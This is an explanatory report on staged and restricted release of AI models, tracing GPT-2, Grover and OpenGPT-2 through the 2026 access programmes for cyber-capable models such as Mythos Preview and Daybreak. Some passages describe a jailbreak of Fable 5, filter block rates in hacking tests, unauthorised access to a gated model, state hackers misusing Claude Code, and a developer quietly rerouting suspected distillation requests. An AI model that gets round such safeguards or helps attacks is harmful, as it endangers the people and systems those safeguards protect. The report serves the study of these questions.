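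In May OpenAI also began sharing the two larger versions privately with partners in AI and security. It published about 250,000 text samples from each of the four sizes at each setting, so outsiders could study the full model's output before they could run it.

By November, withholding the full model protected little, because other developers had released larger language models since August. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the community a test case of a complete staged release. The last part of the delay therefore served mainly to demonstrate the procedure.

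### What the partners found

Four outside institutions studied the model while the full version was still private. At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed its articles. OpenAI reported in August that 72 percent of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. A person had generated the samples and periodically picked some to show to readers, much as the staff of a disinformation campaign would. The result is therefore weaker evidence of how credible the model's articles would be without a person selecting them.

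Researchers at Cornell also asked people to rate the credibility of each version's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The version released in August thus scored 0.65 points higher than its predecessor, and the full model only 0.19 points higher again. OpenAI gave that small increase as a reason for releasing the full model. This is the clearest example of the interval between releases producing information that affected a decision. But the comparison required partners with access to the unreleased model, and they could have made it even if OpenAI had released none of the smaller versions.

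To study deliberate misuse, researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism gave GPT-2 further training on material from four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism). The resulting models could generate propaganda for each. This showed that misuse was possible, but not that any extremist group wanted such a tool or would gain from having it.

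The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas studied whether detectors still worked on retrained versions of the model. Retraining is an obvious way to evade a detector, and OpenAI had found that it made detectors less accurate. OpenAI also drafted a standard legal agreement for sharing unreleased models and published it for other organisations to use.

### Why 95 percent detection was not enough

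OpenAI built its own detector by training RoBERTa, a separate public language model, to tell GPT-2's output from ordinary web pages. The detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text. OpenAI did not consider this accurate enough for a detector working alone, and in August it had suggested that a usable system would probably need 99.9 to 99.99 percent accuracy.

Because people write most of the text online, even a fairly accurate detector can flag more human posts than machine-written ones. Suppose GPT-2 wrote 10,000 of the million posts a platform receives. A detector that is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds of text would flag 9,500 of GPT-2's posts and 49,500 human ones, so only about one flag in six would be correct. At 99.9 percent accuracy, it would flag 9,990 of GPT-2's posts and 990 human ones, so about nine flags in ten would be correct.

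OpenAI recommended combining detectors with human judgement, public education and information about where a text came from. It released its own detector in November, accepting that this would also help people evade it. So after nine months of work, the main technical defence still fell well short of OpenAI's standard for it.

### Grover and the Allen Institute's own staged release

While OpenAI was releasing GPT-2 in stages, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a similar model called Grover. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers et al., 2019) describes how Grover writes news articles from details such as a headline, a date and the name of a website. Its largest version had 1.5 billion weights, the same number as GPT-2. The team trained it on 120 gigabytes of news in two weeks, spending $25,000 on computing and $10,000 on collecting the data.

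Paid online workers rated articles for trustworthiness on a scale of 1 to 3. Each category had 100 articles, and three people rated each article. Propaganda written by people averaged 2.19. When Grover rewrote it, the average rose to 2.42, a statistically significant difference.

The team based its argument for release on detection. After training on 5,000 Grover articles, the best existing detectors distinguished Grover's writing from human news with 73 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A detector built from the largest Grover reached 92 percent. When the detector was built from the middle-sized Grover, which had 355 million weights, accuracy on the largest version's articles fell to about 80 percent. Zellers and colleagues concluded that keeping strong generators private would leave defenders with little recourse.

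The Grover team nevertheless staged its release too. It published its code and the smaller models, and shared the largest with more than 30 research teams that had applied. Rowan Zellers gave three reasons for this openness in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. The model could not yet do much damage, because an attacker would still need a lot of human labour to keep its output on message. Others could easily reproduce it, and researchers needed the weights to study attacks and defences. Zellers was not satisfied with the arrangement, though. Checking every applicant took a lot of time, and his team had set the rules alone, so the next group might choose different ones.

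The restriction was also incomplete, because Grover's public website let visitors generate articles with the full-size model. *Testing The Limits of Grover The Neural Fake News Detector*, written by an enthusiastic user, described this as rather like a back door to the full GPT-2. So within about four months of OpenAI's announcement, anyone could produce fake news with a model the size of the full GPT-2, though only through a page that its owners could switch off. In September the Grover team released the largest model's weights publicly, reasoning that this would do little further harm after several other large releases.

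### Two students reproduce the full model

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but none had published a full-size model. The start-up Hugging Face decided not to release a large version. AI21 Labs released only a 345-million-weight version of its own generator, the same size that OpenAI and the Grover team had made public. It did so out of respect for its colleagues, although it did not think GPT-2's risks justified the caution.

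That restraint ended the same month, when Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2 in *OpenGPT-2*. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no previous experience in language modelling.

The students started from Grover's published code, kept most of its training settings, and changed what the model learned to predict so that it matched GPT-2. OpenAI had not released its dataset but had said it chose pages by following links that Reddit users had rated well. The students collected pages the same way, kept those in English, and removed near-duplicates and very short texts. They also removed Wikipedia, because several standard tests draw on it.

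The students estimated that training cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google supplied through a research programme. Their model had similar perplexity to GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so similar values suggest similar skill, but they don't establish that people would have found the two models' articles equally convincing, which the students did not test.

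Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, and that if two beginners could copy it, many other people could too. They also argued that publishing a large language model would help defenders, because such models were the best tools for detecting generated text.

The first public copy of the full GPT-2 model appeared about six months after OpenAI's announcement, a lag within the range that researchers measure for open models today. The copy relied on OpenAI's paper describing the model's design and on training code from the Grover team, which had released the code but withheld its largest weights. Anyone with that code and $50,000 could train replacements for the withheld weights.

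### Three verdicts from 2019

The deep learning engineer Chip Huyen told MIT Technology Review that the staged release had not been particularly useful because the work was so easy to replicate. That is right about anyone with money and some technical skill, such as a government running a propaganda campaign, but less clearly right about everyone else. The groups that could copy GPT-2 held their copies back for months, and during that time a spammer without an engineer had only the smaller public versions and Grover's website. But such a delay lasts only until one capable group publishes its copy, and replication was cheap enough, at $50,000, that some group would soon do so.

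Cohen went further and said that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Grover's results partly support him, because a detector built from the middle-sized model was about 12 percentage points less accurate than one built from the largest. OpenAI's detector is evidence against his claim, because it reached about 95 percent accuracy without GPT-2's weights, using only samples of the model's output and of human-written web pages. OpenAI had published both kinds of sample in May. The two figures come from different tests, so they do not show which method is better, but they suggest that outsiders could have done much of the work on detection from samples. However, before August only the chosen partners could retrain the full model as an attacker might and check whether a detector still caught its output.

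The third verdict was that the precedent mattered more than the delay. Huyen thought people would now see staged release as an option. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry body that included OpenAI, called it a useful experiment because it made the field debate the subject. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the intention but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, said the field would need historical examples of handling high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create them where none existed.

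There is decent evidence that the staged release influenced other developers in 2019, when Grover's team and AI21 Labs both followed OpenAI's lead. The idea was still under discussion in 2021, when *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposed improving on it with a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who receives early access. Under OpenAI's arrangement, the developer picks who examines its model, and those people may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results.

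The precedent's effect on later developers is harder to establish. Google, DeepMind and OpenAI all later cited misuse when they kept language models private. But they also had commercial reasons to do so, which grew stronger as models became more valuable, so withholding the weights doesn't show whether they were protecting the public or their products.

### Why the lack of harm does not settle the matter

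In November 2019 OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse". It had found some online discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. The company acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

The absence of observed serious misuse does not show whether the fear of GPT-2 was baseless, as critics can argue, or whether caution worked, as supporters can. The result would have been the same if the model was harmless or if it was dangerous and the delay gave people time to prepare. Misuse may also have gone unnoticed, which is hard to rule out because the best detectors were not reliable enough to search the internet for generated text.

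Other evidence favours the first explanation. The defences were still weak in November, so they can hardly have kept people safe. By then, a public copy of the full model had been available for more than two months, and OpenAI had found no misuse of it. The model also failed about half the time on familiar subjects and needed a person to select and correct its output, so it did not save a propagandist much work. GPT-2 therefore likely posed little danger in 2019, in which case even a perfectly enforced delay could have prevented very little harm.

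This is weaker evidence about whether OpenAI's decision was reasonable in February, when nobody had run the studies. A few months of partial access is a small sacrifice for finding out that a model is not very dangerous. But the delay held back researchers who wanted to build on the full model, and nobody measured how much work they lost.

### GPT-3 and the value of closed weights

OpenAI announced GPT-2's successor, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, in 2020 and offered hosted access to it but never released the weights. Meta's OPT-175B, the first model of comparable size whose weights outsiders could obtain, followed in May 2022. That gap was about two years, compared with six months for GPT-2.

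In research for the think tank Rethink Priorities, Ben Cottier estimated how much of such a gap came from OpenAI keeping its code and data private. He looked at OPT-175B and GPT-NeoX-20B, a smaller open model that the volunteer group EleutherAI released in February 2022. The ranges are his 90 percent confidence intervals.

| What developers could or could not use | Model | Estimated effect on its release |
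|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training code, unpublished | GPT-NeoX-20B | Delayed by 2 months (1 to 6 months) |
| GPT-3's training code, unpublished | OPT-175B | Delayed by 2 weeks (1 to 6 weeks) |
| Large datasets and the code to prepare them, unavailable | GPT-NeoX-20B | Delayed by 4 weeks (1 to 10 weeks) |
| GPT-3's training settings, published | GPT-NeoX-20B | Brought forward by 2 weeks (0 to 6 weeks) |

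These estimates are one researcher's best guesses, and he said he was highly uncertain about them. He inferred the two-month figure partly from the age of EleutherAI's project, whose contributors had worked on it regularly for more than a year, mostly part-time. Even the upper ends of his ranges leave most of the two years unexplained. Secrecy about code and data held back the volunteers more than it held back Meta, which had experienced engineers who could write their own code.

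Most of the remaining gap probably came from the cost of training and the shortage of people who knew how to do it. Cottier estimated that the computing for OPT-175B cost about $6 million, with an interval of $4 million to $10 million. That is roughly 120 times the cost of the Brown students' copy of GPT-2, and far more than a research programme is likely to give two students. Withholding a model's weights can therefore delay others for much longer when the model is expensive to reproduce, even if the developer publishes a paper explaining how it works.

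### How far the lesson carries to stronger models

GPT-2's history is a poor reason to dismiss later warnings. OpenAI worried about a harm that nobody had demonstrated, from a model that often wrote nonsense, and the worry seems to have been exaggerated. But whether a newer model is dangerous depends on what that model can do. Zellers wrote in The Gradient in 2019 that the true danger lay in models even bigger than Grover and GPT-2, which could be true even if OpenAI warned too early.

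The kind of harm also affects what defenders can do with the time. Those who received Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 could repair the software flaws it found. GPT-2's partners could measure how easily it fooled readers, but this did not make readers harder to fool, and a detector trained on one model's writing needs updating when the next model appears.

A delay also has to last as long as the work it is meant to allow. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that substantial research on a model's social effects takes many weeks, often months and sometimes years. Stability AI opened hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 and planned to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them after only 12 days.

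OpenAI's procedure also relied on danger increasing gradually with model size. It released a smaller model, watched how people used it, and used the results to judge the next one. This was a fair assumption for GPT-2, because Cornell's scores rose smoothly from version to version. It is much less safe for an ability that a small model lacks entirely and a larger one has, such as completing an attack on a computer network. In that case, seeing little misuse of the small model would be misleading about the large one. Developers who now stage access usually avoid this problem by giving the same model to more and more people. If they keep the weights private, they can also reverse a step that goes badly, which OpenAI could not do with GPT-2.

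## Whom does a restriction delay?

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can choose who uses it, but it cannot stop the people it turns away from looking for a substitute. The restriction delays each of them until they can get an adequate one, which takes some much longer than others. An intelligence agency can build, copy or steal a model, while a small hospital usually has to wait until somebody sells it a product. The same restriction can therefore delay some defenders for longer than it delays attackers.

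### Routes round a restriction

The simplest substitute for a restricted model is a rival's model. OpenAI unveiled GPT-5.4-Cyber about a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but it also limited the release, according to Semafor's *OpenAI unveils a rival to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). People whom neither company approved had to wait until late August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3, a strong open-weight model.

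A developer can also use distillation to copy a better model's abilities. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* claims that Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American frontier models within months, partly through distillation, but doesn't estimate how much it contributed. Anthropic built safeguards against distillation into Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos model, released on 9 June. According to Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), Anthropic redirected requests that looked like distillation to an older model, at first without telling users. Researchers accused the company of misleading users and hampering work on open models. Anthropic apologised two days after the launch and made the switch visible.

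Gated access protects better against distillation, because outsiders cannot query the model to collect its answers. It does nothing to stop a developer that can train the same skill independently, as Z.ai seems largely to have done.

Stealing a model's weights would put the model beyond its developer's control, whereas misusing an account gives an attacker less freedom because the developer may notice. According to Just Security, in 2025 Anthropic exposed Chinese state-sponsored hackers who had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to target about 30 organisations and had broken into a handful of them. Claude Code was on general sale. To use a gated model, the hackers would first have needed a way into an approved organisation or one of the developer's suppliers.

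### The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

A handful of people in a private online chat group gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model on 7 April, the day the company announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's report that one member was a contractor for Anthropic. The group had reportedly used the model continuously since then, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

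David Lindner, the security chief at the software firm Contrast Security, told Fortune that a leak "was bound to happen". He reasoned that thousands of people probably had access across the approved companies, and that every addition made a leak more likely. A simple calculation illustrates this. If each of *n* people independently has one chance in a thousand of letting an outsider in, the probability of at least one leak is

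P = 1 − 0.999^n

That puts the chance of a leak at about 10 percent for 100 people, 63 percent for 1,000 and 99 percent for 5,000. The rate is invented, but the pattern holds for any small rate. A developer can plausibly keep a model within a very small group. Once thousands of people have access, a leak is almost certain, and admitting another thousand mainly adds more leaks. At that size, detecting and removing intruders quickly matters more than deciding whether to admit one more hospital.

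Lindner also concluded that if a random chat group had gained access, China must already have done so too. He offered no evidence, so this is a guess, but the restriction did fail on its first day for people with the right connection.

### States, criminals and opportunists

Restrictions probably delay governments with large intelligence services the least. These governments can try every route to a restricted capability at once, and they already employ experts who find and exploit software flaws by hand, so a model like Mythos Preview mainly saves them labour. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic's model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) notes that a state can afford the data-centre hardware needed to run a frontier model, even if most thieves could not.

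The release dates suggest an upper limit on the delay for China. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about four months after Mythos Preview, and a Chinese agency could have used GLM-5.3 by then if Z.ai cooperated. The agency may have had an equally good model much earlier, through theft or its own research, but outsiders cannot tell. Governments without such resources have more to gain from a model that does an expert's work and fewer ways to get one early.

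Organised criminals have money but can seldom train a frontier model. They can rent servers and adapt open models, but only after someone else publishes those models. GLM-5.3's weights came out about 20 weeks after Anthropic's announcement, which is a reasonable estimate of how long the restriction delayed a gang with competent technical staff. The estimate relies on release dates because criminals don't announce which models they use. A gang that needed reliable attacks on whole networks had to wait longer, while one that found a misused account may have waited less.

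Low-skilled opportunists probably wait longest, because they depend on tools that are cheap and easy to use. Safeguards on public models also work best against them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5, a publicly available model, five attempts at each of ten multistage hacking exercises. With the ordinary safeguards on, filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With the looser safeguards for approved attack testers, filters blocked none, and the model completed 34.

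If those figures hold outside Anthropic's own test, someone who simply asks for help with an attack gets none, and a developer can stop most opportunists without shutting out everyone else. Determined users are harder to stop. Three days after Fable 5's release, Amazon told the White House about a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's safeguards. In the spring, a week before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities. Restricting access therefore mattered more for stopping opportunists in April than it did by October.

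### Who was admitted in April and June

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. All are American, and many had already used the model for several weeks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other, unnamed organisations that build or maintain critical software. It gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

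American government agencies, including the National Security Agency, had access too. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the White House rejected Anthropic's plan to admit about 70 more companies that spring. Officials believed Anthropic was short of computing power and feared more users would limit the government's own access. At least part of the exclusion therefore came from competition for computing power, not from an effort to keep the model away from attackers.

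On 2 June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. They included suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which had been poorly represented in April. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. The expansion brought the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic again declined to name the new members, but Canada's government confirmed that its national cybersecurity centre was one of them.

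Ten days later, the American government ordered Anthropic to keep all foreign nationals, reportedly including those on its own staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Complying was so complicated that Anthropic shut both models down for everyone. Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos* explains that the order did not explicitly mention the older Mythos Preview, and some Glasswing members kept access to it. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) lists Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos among them.

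Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, would be the first EU body to receive the model. By mid-June, ENISA had learned that it could no longer join. At the end of June, the US government let Anthropic restore some access to Mythos 5, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gets Greenlight From US to Restore Mythos Access* (2026).

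### The defenders who had to wait

The restriction delayed large software vendors only a little. Those in Glasswing got Mythos Preview before anyone else, and others could apply to OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, launched in February. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that by mid-April OpenAI was expanding the programme to hundreds of teams and thousands of individuals. Approved users met fewer refusals, but GPT-5.4-Cyber went first to a limited group, and OpenAI had no model that clearly matched Mythos Preview.

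Small maintainers can matter as much as large vendors. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) gives the example of LiteLLM, a software package used in many major frameworks for building AI agents. Attackers added malicious code to it to steal passwords and keys from people who installed it. From April, open-source maintainers could apply to Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and OpenAI offered them free security scans, which had reached more than 1,000 projects. A maintainer who relied on those scans had some help finding flaws but could not direct the restricted model.

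Hospitals and utilities need more than access to a model. Ee and Kraprayoon call them "trailing-edge organizations", which run essential systems but invest too little in security and compete with banks for scarce specialists. They need staff who can supervise a new tool and fit it into their systems without interrupting services. Some also run old systems for which no patches exist. Their realistic alternative is a product or service from a security supplier, so they have to wait for the supplier to get access and then build something they can use.

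Independent researchers had a quicker route through OpenAI, where individuals could verify their identity starting in February. Even approved researchers complained of persistent refusals, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. At Anthropic, individuals who were not in Glasswing and did not maintain an open-source project could not apply for a Mythos model until October, more than five weeks after they could download GLM-5.3.

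Organisations in excluded countries fell into two very different groups. Those in allied countries depended on decisions made in San Francisco and Washington for access. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* cites an April Politico survey of eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's agency confirmed that it had talked with Anthropic about Mythos, and it could not test the model directly. Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested it. European defenders eventually got a substitute from another American company, OpenAI. Its *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes giving cybersecurity models to ENISA and to French, German and Polish agencies.

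Chinese and Russian companies had no prospect of early access. Just Security argues that they would stay vulnerable to Mythos-level attacks unless they bought more software and services from companies in the American programmes. Chinese companies could also turn to domestic developers such as Z.ai. Russian companies could download those developers' models, but only after their release. Exclusion also gives a rival government a stronger reason to help its own developers catch up, which can shorten the delay for everyone else.

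### Why start with so few?

The Brussels think tank CEPS complained in *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) that early access had gone to companies "already large enough to be in the room", while ENISA spent weeks petitioning a private American company. Just Security expects smaller organisations to move their systems to the few large companies with advanced models. That could make them safer, but it would also leave much of the world's security dependent on those companies.

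The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that restrictions also draw money and attention away from repairing weak systems. It notes that the Trump administration was tightening control of models while proposing to cut $700 million from the federal cybersecurity agency's budget. But it accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, because it was the first model of its kind.

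Supporters of a small first group can reply that a few organisations maintain the software most people use. When Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, its customers receive the fix without needing access to the model. In 2025, before Glasswing existed, Ee and Kraprayoon proposed early access for "keystone defenders" and gave Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as examples. All three became Glasswing launch partners. Every extra user also increases the risk of a leak, which would give attackers the tool before the repairs were finished.

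This is a good argument for starting with the makers of shared software. It applies less well to a utility's custom programs, badly configured networks and equipment that no longer receives updates. It also assumes that customers install the fixes, which often takes weeks or months. The risk of a leak justifies caution in going from dozens of users to thousands, but it is a weaker reason to refuse a water company access once thousands of people at large firms have it.

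### What ordinary users and outside researchers lose

Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, and Anthropic said it had the highest scores yet on a range of programming tests. People who wanted it for work unrelated to security waited nine weeks for Fable 5, then lost access to that too after three days. Fable 5's safeguards also sent risky-looking questions about biology and chemistry to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so some legitimate scientists would have received weaker answers even while Fable 5 was available.

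Ee and Kraprayoon warn that such delays can hold back lifesaving innovations, but they do not estimate how many. For most users, the loss is having to use the best public model instead of the restricted one for a few months. This loss is easy to overlook because it is small for each person and spread over millions of people.

Restricted access also makes a developer's claims harder to check, and Anthropic had commercial reasons to make Mythos Preview sound formidable. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* notes that the June expansion came a day after the company filed to go public, and that some critics considered the restriction a marketing ploy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of the model "fear-based marketing", although OpenAI was restricting a similar model.

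Independent testing answered part of this criticism. Within a week of the announcement, the British institute reported that Mythos Preview was a significant advance on earlier models, though it could not say whether the model could break into well-defended systems. Such tests cannot show whether Anthropic chose the right defenders. Most Glasswing members are unnamed, so outsiders cannot check whether, for example, a neglected water supplier was admitted ahead of another large technology company. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Politico that he found it deeply concerning that companies, rather than regulators, were deciding how to handle such risks.

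### How developers have widened access

In August 2026, Anthropic found a way for more defenders to benefit from Claude Mythos 5 without using the model directly. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a product that scans a customer's own code and returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs. The customer cannot ask the model to write an attack. Anthropic also began working with security suppliers to put Mythos 5 inside tools that hospitals and utilities already use, and offered $35 million in credits for open-source security.

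In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted professionals looser safeguards on less powerful models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers. Defense Access, for work such as analysing malware and confirming flaws, is open to organisations and individuals who verify their identity, and Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days. Red Team Access allows authorised attack testing and is for organisations only. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications within two weeks, but high demand was causing delays. A small testing firm without recognised credentials must be at least a year old and employ two certified testers. Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the American government.

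| Who could newly use a Mythos model | Form of access | Weeks after 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| Launch partners and more than 40 other organisations | Direct use | 0 |
| About 150 more organisations, including power, water and healthcare providers | Direct use | 8 |
| Companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan | Scans of their own code | 19 |
| Approved security teams and individual researchers | Direct use, with filters | 26 |

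GLM-5.3's weights came out in about week 20, before the last group could apply. Approval also did not remove every filter. In Anthropic's test of Opus 5.5, the Defense Access safeguards still interrupted 46 of 50 hacking attempts. Defense Access is not meant for attacks, but a lone researcher who needs to build an exploit to prove that a flaw is serious cannot apply for the next tier.

OpenAI argued from the start for wider access with graduated safeguards. In April it promised to extend Trusted Access for Cyber to governments at every level and to smaller operators such as hospitals, school districts and water utilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*. In May it launched Daybreak, a broader initiative that also supplies security tools and lets approved companies build OpenAI's models into their products. In August it split access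 into two tiers, according to WAM's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity initiative* (2026). Daybreak Blue gives defenders general models with adjusted safeguards, and Daybreak Red adds specialised models for finding and exploiting flaws.

About 2,000 organisations had signed up to Daybreak by September, Cyber Daily reported, roughly ten times as many as Glasswing had in June. But Daybreak has tiers of access, and an organisation can belong to it without having the capability that OpenAI restricts. By OpenAI's own figures, which TechRadar could not verify, the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5 percent of a set of defenders' requests, or 2.0 percent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is reserved for Red users, complied with 95 percent. The set presumably consisted of riskier requests, since OpenAI recommends Blue for most defensive work.

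The weakest defenders got help late. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support for essential services through its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* programme. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) describes the intended recipients as organisations that have long lacked the money, staff and time for cyber defence. A week later, OpenAI said it would approve every verified American government entity for Blue access at half price.

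One pilot runs through an information-sharing centre that serves thousands of American public bodies, including utilities, public hospitals and schools. The pilot gives water systems and other public bodies access to the models and hands-on help with checking and repairing flaws. OpenAI has not said how many organisations are in the first group, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*.

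## What have defenders done with early access?

Project Glasswing is the best test so far of whether defenders use the time a restriction gives them. Anthropic's launch partners had Claude Mythos Preview for about five months before anyone could download GLM-5.3. They found many more flaws than before, and the largest firms fixed many of them. Volunteers who maintain open-source software have fixed only a small share of the flaws reported to them. It is still unclear whether any of this work prevented attacks.

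### What Anthropic offered

Anthropic asked its Glasswing partners to use the model to defend their own software and open-source software. It provided up to $100 million in credits to cover their use during the preview. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned, and published a first update on 22 May.

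Anthropic donated $4 million to organisations that support open-source maintainers: $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the Linux Foundation, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. For every dollar it donated, it offered partners up to $25 in model credits. Partners could use the credits to write fixes as well as to search for flaws, but someone still had to check the fixes and release them.

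### From a suspected flaw to an installed fix

Finding a software flaw protects users only after someone confirms it is real and reports it to the software's maintainers, the maintainers release a fix, and users install it. Anthropic publishes running totals for every stage except installation, but only for open-source software. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that the totals leave out flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

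The May figures below come from Anthropic's update and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a mailing-list post that recorded the first totals. The November figures come from the current version of the dashboard, which Anthropic (2026) last updated on 2 November.

| Stage, open-source software only | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
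| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 (serious ones only) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (serious ones only) | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Fix installed by users | Unknown | Unknown |

Finding flaws is the step with the most evidence. By late May, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them severe. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. In its own scans, Anthropic found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it.

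Anthropic supplied most of these numbers but withheld the details behind them. The security expert Schneier called this a big problem in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and a review of the months since the announcement (Aspen Digital, 2026) cites some evidence for his view. The security researcher Niels Provos reproduced some Mythos findings with publicly available Claude models and a harness, the software that connects a model to tools and organises its work. Reproducing a known finding is easier than discovering it, but the result suggests that some partners could have made progress without the restricted model.

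Validation takes more human work because an outside security firm has to reproduce the flaw, judge its severity and write a report. The firms confirmed 94 percent of what they checked, but not all of those findings were useful. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this rate includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix. A real bug may also be in code that attackers can hardly reach.

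Claude also tends to rate flaws as more severe than maintainers do. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared their ratings where both were public and found that Claude had rated 91.5 percent of the flaws high or critical, while maintainers had rated 51.3 percent that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but anyone can check his comparison against Anthropic's public ledger of findings.

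Confirmed flaws also have to wait to be reported. By November, the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but maintainers had received reports of only 1,862 of them. Some of the other 4,147 were duplicates or already known, and Anthropic says that many more were waiting because it lacked the capacity to report them. It sent a further 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because they had asked for them. This left maintainers to do the checking that paid firms would otherwise have done. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. The maintainers of curl decided that 19 of the 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

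Anthropic normally waits 90 days after telling maintainers about a flaw before it publishes the details, or about 45 days after a fix appears. If it has credible evidence that attackers are already using the flaw, it aims for seven days. If a maintainer does not answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to pass the report to an outside coordinator. These deadlines put pressure on slow maintainers, but details of a flaw can become public before it is fixed.

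The open-source numbers fall most sharply at the fixing stage. Maintainers had fixed 12 percent of the reported flaws by November. The true rate is likely to be higher, because some of the reports were only weeks old and Anthropic probably missed some fixes. Even so, the backlog of reported but unfixed flaws roughly tripled between May and November, from 1,499 to 4,458, because maintainers fixed about 100 a month while Anthropic reported about 650. At that rate of fixing, clearing the November backlog would take almost four years even if no new reports arrived.

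*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) also reports VulnCheck's much lower total of 217 fixes, only 15 of them since September. Anthropic's dashboard shows 629. VulnCheck used the ledger, which lists findings individually and names the affected project only after the disclosure period ends. Garrity could name the projects behind the 202 fixes he counted in September, so the ledger may leave out fixes for flaws that are still confidential. If so, the dashboard gives the better total, but outsiders cannot verify it yet.

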